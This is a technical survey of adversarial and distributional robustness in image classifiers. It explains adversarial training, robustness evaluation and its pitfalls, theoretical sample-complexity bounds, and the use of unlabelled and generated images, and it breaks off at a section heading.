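# Adversarial and distributional robustness with few labels, imbalanced classes and continual learning

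## What robustness is and how it is measured

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from those it was trained on. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate changes. For example, an attacker may alter a photograph of a dog by an amount too small to notice and cause an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) to label it a truck. Robustness to distribution shift is resistance to unplanned changes, such as differences in images after a hospital buys a new scanner.

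Most research on adversarial or distributional robustness assumes a training set that is large, fully labelled, balanced across classes and available all at once. Medical archives and wildlife cameras rarely supply such data, because labels cost money, some classes are rare, and new data keep arriving after training has finished.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition, which uses a distance measure d and a number ε, the perturbation budget. If a classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, then a valid input z is an adversarial example for x when d(x, z) ≤ ε and the classifier assigns z to any class other than c.

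The distance is most often the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The field's default test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Its standard budget is 8/255, which means that each colour value can change by at most eight of its 256 levels. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

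A threat model specifies the attacker's budget and what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a white-box attacker as one that knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence, but not the random numbers that the defence will draw at test time. A black-box attacker works without the model's internals, for instance by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Two robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured under the same threat model.

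*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to their adding up across features. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every one of n features by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by εmn. The same change per pixel therefore has a larger effect when there are more pixels. The paper's linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when every pixel could move by a quarter of its range.

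### Adversarial training, one step at a time

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss (a number that is large when the prediction is bad), y for the correct label, S for the set of permitted changes and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest, and the trainer solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

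For a deep network nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L ) ]

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. A single step from the clean image with α = ε is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues.

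For example, a classifier with two features might compute the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ and predict the positive class when s is positive. The point (0.6, 0.5) belongs to that class and is classified correctly, with a score of 0.7. The attack can change each feature by at most ε = 0.3 and moves it by α = 0.2 per step. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient at this point is about (−0.66, 0.33), and its signs are (−1, +1). The first step therefore leads to (0.4, 0.7), where the score is 0.1 and the prediction is still correct. The second step leads to (0.2, 0.9). Each feature is now 0.4 from its starting value, more than ε allows, so the projection moves the point back to (0.3, 0.8). The score there is −0.2, so the classifier wrongly predicts the negative class.

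Further steps don't move the point, because it is already in a corner of the permitted square. A random change within the same budget would make this classifier wrong less than 3% of the time. In total, the attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Training on the worst case therefore amounts to requiring correct answers to clear the boundary by at least 0.9.

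In adversarial training of a deep network, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images. The extra steps typically make training more than ten times slower. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

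Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a method around that exchange. They split the robust error into the ordinary error plus a boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The two can pull against each other. Imagine inputs spread along a line, with the correct label flipping every ε. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, yet an attacker can push every input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

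min over θ of E [ CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for fitting labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and x′ ranges over the inputs within ε of x. Plain PGD training compares the prediction for the altered image with the true label and never uses the clean image. TRADES fits the label on the clean image and separately penalises the model when its prediction for the altered image differs from its prediction for the clean one. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test with a small network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. The second term does not use the label y, so TRADES can learn robustness from unlabelled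 images.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Testers cannot try every change, so they run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss changes that would cause an error, so the measured accuracy can be higher than the true one but never lower. Mądry and colleagues measured the same network's accuracy at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

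A mathematical proof of robustness gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and it still classified 93.96% of the images correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Bounds this close are rare, and for larger images usually only the upper bound is available.

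The bound can be very loose when a model's gradients are masked, meaning that they no longer point towards nearby adversarial examples that still exist. Multiplying both weights of the two-feature classifier by 1,000 is enough to mask its gradients. Every prediction stays the same, including the wrong one at (0.3, 0.8), but the score at the starting point becomes 700. The loss there is almost perfectly flat, and a computer working at ordinary precision rounds the gradient to zero. PGD therefore takes no step, and the tester records the point as robust.

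Some published defences make gradients unusable, whether by accident or by design. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Some contained operations with no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. The most useful warning sign listed in the study is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse.

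Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each defence. It runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if none of them causes a misclassification. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their own step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides one difference between class scores by another, so rescaling all the scores has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradient. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

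Even so, AutoAttack is a minimum standard. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of the image. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the defence's accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a specific defence. It used a plain average in place of the defence's rule for combining predictions, averaged gradients over many random draws, and reduced accuracy to 10.9%. For any defence that departs from standard adversarial training, accuracy under an adaptive attack is the result to look for.

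TRADES sometimes masks gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing by PGD would have favored a network about half as robust. At β = 3 and their default settings, seven runs in ten had inflated PGD scores like this, and at β = 6 none did. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also raised the risk. A PGD score reported without an AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly for a new variant of TRADES.

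*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, trained with full data and tested with AutoAttack. The best model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. The average model has 53.4% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is about 7.6 points below that of a comparable network without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the average robust accuracy is 32.1%.

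### Distribution shift

An attacker studies the model and picks the most damaging change for each input. A natural shift changes the whole population of inputs and does not depend on the model. Testers measure robustness to a natural shift by computing ordinary accuracy on data from the new population. This avoids the problem of weak attacks, but the result may be a poor guide to accuracy under other shifts. For example, models that withstand artificial blur and noise can still fail on photographs from a different source.

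Distribution shifts differ in what changes. In an input shift, the inputs look different but their relationship to the labels stays the same. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals may be used on slides from another hospital that prepares them differently. In a shift of class proportions, each class looks the same but its share changes. A disease that affects one in a hundred patients at a general clinic may affect one in five at a specialist hospital, and a model trained at the clinic will diagnose it too rarely at the hospital.

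A shift in group proportions changes the mix of groups within a class. For example, when most land birds in a dataset appear in front of land, a model can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails on land birds photographed over water. If those pictures become more common, accuracy drops even though none of them is of a new type. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and some training methods, such as Group DRO, target it directly.

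*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers both new sources and changed proportions in one framework. It treats the data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, and a shift as a change in the weights. The model faces a new source if a test domain had zero weight in training, whereas only the proportions have changed if every test domain appeared in training. In one of the ten datasets, the task is to identify land use from satellite images. A model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, though its training data included both regions.

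### Four shortages of training data

Robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, so any shortage of data harms it more. Shortages take several forms, each with its own standard experiment.

In the few-label setting, inputs are plentiful but most are unlabelled. A typical setup keeps the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and hides those of the other 46,000. One remedy is to train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the rest. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this with TRADES. It trains on the true labels and pseudo-labels together, and penalises changes in the model's predictions under attack on both sets of images.

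Few-shot learning is harder because the examples themselves are scarce. The common benchmark mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of 600 photographs each. Researchers train the model on 64 classes, tune it on 16 and test it on the remaining 20. Each test draws five of those 20 classes and gives the model a support set of one or five labelled images per class. The model must then classify a query set of other images from the same five classes. Its score is the average over many such tests.

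Imbalanced data have labels, but most of the examples belong to a few head classes, leaving few in each tail class. Researchers build CIFAR10-LT by removing progressively more training images from each class of CIFAR-10. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class keeps its 5,000 training images and the smallest keeps 50.

Average accuracy is a poor guide when classes are imbalanced because it can hide failure on a single class. Suppose a test set has 960 images of a common class and 40 of a rare one, and a model classifies 95% of the common images and 10% of the rare ones correctly. Its accuracy is (912 + 4) / 1,000 = 91.6%, even though it misses 90% of the rare class. A model that always answers "common" would score 96%. Giving every class the same number of test images only partly solves the problem. If nine of ten classes have 60% robust accuracy and the tenth has 0%, the average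 is still 54%.

Attacks make the disparity worse. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain PGD training on CIFAR10-LT gives 56.3% clean and 26.3% robust accuracy over all classes, but only 46.3% and 13.2% on the tail classes. Under attack, the model loses about half of its correct answers overall and more than 70% of them in the tail.

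In continual learning, the data may be complete and balanced, but they arrive in sequence. *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) studies the version in which every task brings new classes. For example, CIFAR-10 can be split into five tasks of two classes each. The model learns aeroplanes and cars, then birds and cats, and so on, and at the end it must tell all ten classes apart. When it trains on birds and cats, the earlier images are gone or survive only in a small replay buffer of fixed size. Ordinary training in these conditions leads to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model learned before. The model can lose its resistance to attack as well as its ability to recognise old classes, so testers attack the old tasks again after each new one and record the change in robust accuracy on them, which is called robust backward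 transfer.

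## Why robust classification needs more data

An adversarially trained network can withstand attacks on its training images and still fail when new images are attacked. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The training set was apparently too small for robust classification, though it was large enough for ordinary classification. To find out whether a better training method could close the gap, they studied an artificial problem simple enough for proofs.

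### The Gaussian model

The problem has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is the centre of the positive class (in the previous section it stood for a model's parameters), and −θ is the centre of the negative class. The noise g consists of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets its strength. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The learner is given n labelled inputs but not θ.

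Multiplying a training input by its label gives a noisy copy of θ. The learner averages these copies to get w, the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier's predicted label for an input x is the sign of the score w·x.

For example, let d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 3.7, half the fourth root of d. The sign of a single coordinate predicts the class correctly only 61% of the time, but one training example is enough to classify well. On a new positive input, θ contributes about 3,072 to the score, or 1 per coordinate. The noise contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of about 800. The classifier errs only when this total falls nearly four standard deviations below its mean, which happens well under 0.1% of the time.

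An attacker who knows the weights can shift every feature in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up instead of canceling. As in the earlier two-feature example, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights learned from one noisy example are large, averaging about 3.1 in absolute value. At ε = 0.5, the attack therefore lowers the score by about 4,700, which is more than θ contributes, and the robust error is about 98%.

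A classifier that used θ as its weights would be robust. Each weight would have size 1, so the attack would lower the score by only 1,536 and errors would almost never occur. The learner is not given θ, but it can approximate θ by averaging more examples, because averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n. With ten examples, the average absolute weight falls to about 1.3 and the robust error drops below 0.1%.

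In general, when noise dominates the weights, each weight has a typical size of about σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by roughly εdσ/√n, while θ contributes d. The classifier therefore becomes robust once n exceeds about ε²σ². For ordinary classification from one example, the random part of the score, about σ²√d, only has to stay below d, so σ can be as large as about d^(1/4). At that noise level σ² is about √d, so robust classification needs on the order of ε²√d examples where ordinary classification needs one.

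### The upper and lower bounds

Schmidt and colleagues proved this growth from both sides. Their upper bound assumes that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, the averaging classifier then has a robust error of at most 1% if

n ≥ 64 ε² √d, for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼.

For smaller ε, one example is enough for robustness too, so very weak attacks don't raise the data requirement at all.

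The lower bound covers every learning method, including neural networks with unlimited computing power. It assumes that the coordinates of θ are themselves independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that σ is proportional to d^(1/4). The expected robust error is then at least (1 − 1/d)/2, practically a coin toss, if

n ≤ c ε² √d / log d

for some constant c. To see why, consider the learner's best estimate of θ after n examples. It is the average of the noisy copies, shrunk towards zero, and the fewer the examples, the stronger the shrinkage. If no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner has seen, the two classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero, and any rule is wrong half the time. The factor log d enters because the attacker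 must be able to cancel the largest of d coordinates, not just a typical one.

This attacker changes every input of a class in the same way and does not need to know the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also holds for a distribution shift that moves the class centres by up to ε in each coordinate.

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. This number leaves out the constants, so it is useful only for seeing how the requirement grows. An input with four times as many coordinates needs about twice as many examples. With the constants, the upper bound at ε = ¼ is 222 examples and the lower bound is less than one, so neither gives a useful count at this size.

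Real images could also be easier to classify robustly than the model's data. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may have less noise, and that a learner with prior knowledge of θ would need fewer examples. Still, their experiments show the same pattern. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers). The networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

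### When the choice of classifier matters

In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a template for its class with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least on the order of d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for ordinary classification.

Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. When ε is proportional to τ, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. When ε is more than three times τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

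The problem disappears if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1. An attack with ε below 1 cannot flip a sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and one example is enough for robust classification as well.

MNIST images are nearly black and white, so they resemble this second model. When Schmidt and colleagues put a similar thresholding step at the front of a network, the network needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where colour values fall anywhere in the range, the step made no significant difference. A defence that needs little data on MNIST may therefore be relying on the near-binary pixels, so its MNIST results are weak evidence of how well it would work on photographs.

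### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

The extra examples in the Gaussian model serve to average out noise in the inputs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that most of them do not need labels. They set σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), so that n₀ labelled examples give a rough classifier that is wrong at most a third of the time. With labels alone, 4ε²√(n₀d) examples are enough to bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%. Their theorem reaches the same error with n₀ labelled examples and

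288 ε² √(n₀d)

unlabelled inputs. It requires ε to be below ½ and ε²√(d/n₀) to exceed a fixed constant, which means that d must be much larger than n₀. The number of inputs is 72 times larger than with full labelling, but for a fixed n₀ the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension.

The method is self-training. The learner uses the rough classifier to give each unlabelled input a pseudo-label, then multiplies each input by its pseudo-label and averages the results to get new weights.

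Multiplying an input by its pseudo-label gives a noisy copy of θ if the label is correct and a noisy copy of −θ if it is wrong. If two thirds of the labels are correct, the copies average to (2/3 − 1/3)θ, or θ/3, plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The vector θ/3 is shorter than θ but points the same way, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights. With more inputs, the new weights therefore turn towards θ, and the final classifier becomes more accurate than the one that supplied its labels.

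The pseudo-labels depend partly on the noise. An input whose noise points along the rough classifier's weights is more likely to get a positive label, so noise in that direction does not average out. Noise in the other d − 1 directions does, because it is independent of the pseudo-labels. When d is large, the error left in that one direction is small compared with θ.

The factor of 72 comes from a conservative proof, which allows for a signal as weak as θ/6. A signal one sixth as strong requires 36 times as many inputs, and the proof doubles that number as a safety margin.

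Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proved a similar theorem for lower noise, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1%. At this noise level, a single labelled example is enough to produce an accurate classifier, so nearly all the pseudo-labels are right. Carmon and colleagues' theorem tests self-training harder because it starts from a much less accurate classifier.

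### Where self-training fails

After pseudo-labelling, the strength of the remaining signal is 1 minus twice the first classifier's error rate, and the number of inputs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that strength. An error rate of 10% leaves a signal of 0.8, which requires about 1.6 times as many inputs as true labels would. An error rate of 45% leaves a signal of 0.1, which requires about 100 times as many. At 50% no signal remains, so more unlabelled data doesn't help. Self-training therefore needs enough labels to train a reasonably accurate ordinary classifier before it can add robustness.

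Self-training also needs more unlabelled data when some of it is irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues analysed a mixture in which only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belong to the two classes and the rest are pure noise. The learner then needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled inputs as it would if all of them were relevant. If one input in ten is relevant, it needs 100 times as many overall, including ten times as many relevant ones. They also proved that self-training cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor.

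Irrelevant inputs do less harm when they are pure noise, because noise averages out. If they form their own clusters, such as photographs of objects outside the task, the average may lean towards the direction that separates those clusters, and collecting more of these inputs will not correct this.

The Gaussian model also leaves out any conflict between clean and robust accuracy, since weights equal to θ give both the best clean accuracy and near-perfect robust accuracy. On real images, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a shortage of data may be only part of the reason.

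### How general the gap is

The results so far concern particular distributions, but learning theorists more often fix a family of classifiers and ask how many examples are enough for every distribution. They usually measure the family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. Linear classifiers of the kind above have VC dimension d. If some member of the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the error rate the learner will accept.

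Two independent papers from 2026 show that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves this when some classifier in the family makes no errors under attack. The best earlier bound was exponential in the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves the same result and also matches the ordinary rate when every classifier in the family makes some errors.

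These theorems are compatible with the Gaussian gap. For linear classifiers on 3,072 coordinates, ordinary learning already needs thousands of examples in the worst case. Gaussian data are unusually easy, since ordinary learning succeeds with one example, and a robust requirement that grows as √d is still below the worst case. Robust learning therefore needs extra data on some easy problems, but robustness does not raise the worst-case requirement.

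The theorems also don't apply to adversarial training as researchers normally run it. Idealised adversarial training picks the classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors on the training set under attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail however many examples the learner has, even for a family of VC dimension 1. The 2026 proofs instead use a learner that trains many robust classifiers on random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may be vulnerable to some change to a given input, but classifiers trained on different subsamples are vulnerable to different changes, so on most inputs no single change fools the majority.

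Montasser's method can take a lot of computation because the number of training runs it needs is proportional to the dual VC dimension. This dimension equals d for linear classifiers but can be exponential in the VC dimension for other families. He proved that for some of those families, no learner that relies on such training runs can succeed with fewer, even with unlimited data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would make adversarially trained neural networks more robust.

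The √d gap also appears in in-context learning, where a model reads labelled examples as part of its input and classifies a new case without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. With one example, they come close to the best possible clean accuracy, but they need on the order of √d examples to come equally close to the best robust accuracy. The theorem assumes that the noise stays fixed as d grows and that the attack is strong enough to cancel most of the distance between a class centre and the boundary.

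A weaker robustness goal can remove the need for extra data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies probabilistic robustness, which lets a classifier fail on a small share of the permitted changes to each input. For some families of classifiers, this takes no more examples than ordinary learning, even when the share is tiny. Probabilistic robustness may be enough against random disturbances, but a deliberate attacker will search for the changes that still fool the classifier.

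Unlabelled data cannot always replace labels. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes a 2022 result by Attias and colleagues for general families of classifiers. If some classifier in the family makes no errors under attack, the number of labels needed depends on a quantity that can be much smaller than the VC dimension, and the remaining training data can be unlabelled. No such guarantee is possible when every classifier in the family makes some errors under attack. Image collections with ambiguous or wrong labels fall into this second case, so only experiments can show how much unlabelled images help.

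## Adversarial training with unlabelled and generated data

In the Gaussian model, a rough classifier can label new inputs well enough to train a robust one. Carmon and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks and called it robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without attacks.
2. Use this classifier to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
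3. Train a second network on both sets of images with a robust loss such as TRADES.

The last step minimises

Σ R(xᵢ, yᵢ) + w · Σ R(uⱼ, ŷⱼ)

Here R is the robust loss, the xᵢ are labelled images with labels yᵢ, the uⱼ are unlabelled images with pseudo-labels ŷⱼ, and w is the weight of each unlabelled image. Carmon and colleagues used ten unlabelled images for every labelled one and set w to 0.1 so that the two sets had equal influence.

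The first step trains the classifier without attacks because the classifier only has to label clean images, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, it had 96.0% clean accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the final robust network.

Uesato and colleagues independently tested almost the same procedure, with plain PGD training in place of TRADES, and called it unsupervised adversarial training.

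### Stable predictions without pseudo-labels

A simpler method skips the pseudo-labels. On unlabelled images, it uses only the second term of TRADES, which trains the network to keep its predictions stable and needs no labels.

The case for this method is that unlabelled images can help with errors caused by instability, which make up most robust errors. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, these boundary errors were about three times as common as ordinary ones.

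However, stability alone does not separate the classes, so the network has to learn to do that from the labelled images alone. The predictions it has to match are also less accurate than pseudo-labels, because they come from a network still in robust training.

Carmon and colleagues compared the two methods using the full CIFAR-10 training set and the same 500,000 unlabelled images. Stability alone gave 56.5% robust accuracy under PGD, barely above the 55.4% of TRADES without the extra images, while self-training gave 62.5%. Penalising uncertain predictions, a common addition in semi-supervised learning, made the stability method worse. On a smaller network, the strongest penalty they tried cut its robust accuracy from 53.6% to 15.4%.

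Uesato and colleagues found a smaller difference. Pseudo-labels were clearly better on CIFAR-10 when unlabelled images were plentiful, but the two methods did about equally well on SVHN. Combining them worked best, and Uesato and colleagues used the combination in most of their later experiments.

### Replacing labels and adding images

The 2019 experiments tested two uses of unlabelled data. Some hid most of the labels in a dataset to see whether pseudo-labels could replace them. Others kept every label and added new images, so they don't show what happens when labels are scarce.

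| Dataset and source | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With pseudo-labels | With true labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, Uesato and colleagues | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, Carmon and colleagues | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
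| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 50,000 | 500,000 | 55.4% | 62.5% | no true labels available |

The two SVHN rows use different perturbation budgets, so they are not comparable with each other.

In the first row, the unlabelled images add 21.7 points before rounding, about 94% of what they would add with their true labels. On SVHN, where Uesato and colleagues kept only 1,000 labels, the share is about 91%. In the third row, using pseudo-labels instead of true labels lowers the result by less than half a point, but the pseudo-labels came from a classifier trained on 73,000 labelled images.

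For the last row, Carmon and colleagues took new images resembling CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in the collection fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier to recognise those classes plus an eleventh for everything else. They then kept the 50,000 most confident matches per class and removed near-copies of test images.

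Ordinary self-training on these images raised clean accuracy to 96.4% but left robust accuracy at zero, so the extra data improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training. They help partly by preventing robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving. Without the extra images, the same training settings caused robust overfitting, and robust accuracy ended at 50.8%. Cutout and AutoAugment, two strong methods of altering the existing images, did not match TRADES with early stopping.

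These figures come from PGD-type attacks, which can overstate robustness, but two other tests support the gain. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The resulting accuracy is guaranteed with high statistical confidence, so a weak attack cannot inflate it. At a budget of 2/255, the extra images raised this guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for the same set-up as 49.2% without the extra images and 58.6% with them.

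Uesato and colleagues used images from the same web collection with less success. With 200,000 extra images and an unchanged network, robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points under a stronger one. Their best result, a gain of 3.7 points under the stronger attack, also required a network about three times as deep. With 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy fell below that of TRADES trained without extra images, which they attributed to irrelevant images in the added data. Their filter had no class for images outside the target categories, which may explain why Carmon and colleagues could use 500,000 images without this problem.

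### Generated images

Collecting half a million suitable photographs is often impossible, and since about 2021 researchers have mostly generated the extra images. They usually use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Some generators can produce a picture of a requested class, and that class serves as the label. A classifier has to pseudo-label the pictures from other generators.

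The generator typically learns from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier. It supplies many more distinct images on which to train stable predictions, although it adds no new facts about the world. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes generated data as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

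Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took adversarial training with generated data furthest in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still names this model as the state of the art, although Bunzel's compilation of leaderboard models includes one at 75.3%.

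To find out what more data would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᵇ / Dᶜ + E(1 + FID)ᵉ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as images are added, but the third depends on neither. Poor images raise the third term, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their low quality. Any increase in computing power should be split about equally between network size and data when the images are good, but should go mostly into a larger network with the worst images.

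The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 74% model used. That estimate extrapolates very far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods and architectures don't improve, so it is better evidence about current methods than about what is possible.

The predicted ceiling may also reflect a flaw in the test. In a small study, people agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked images, because some attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show. A network that labelled these images as people do would therefore score about 90%.

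More generated data also help networks with provable robustness guarantees. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports gains of up to eight points in guaranteed accuracy for networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size requires adding more data than the last.

The diffusion model's internal features, computed while it removes noise, are somewhat resistant to small attacks. Huang and colleagues therefore also use these features in adversarial training, adding a loss that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and it added to the gain from generated images.

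All these results use a full training set. A generator trained on a few hundred images might produce much worse images, so the 74% record is not evidence about small datasets.

### Choosing images near the decision boundary

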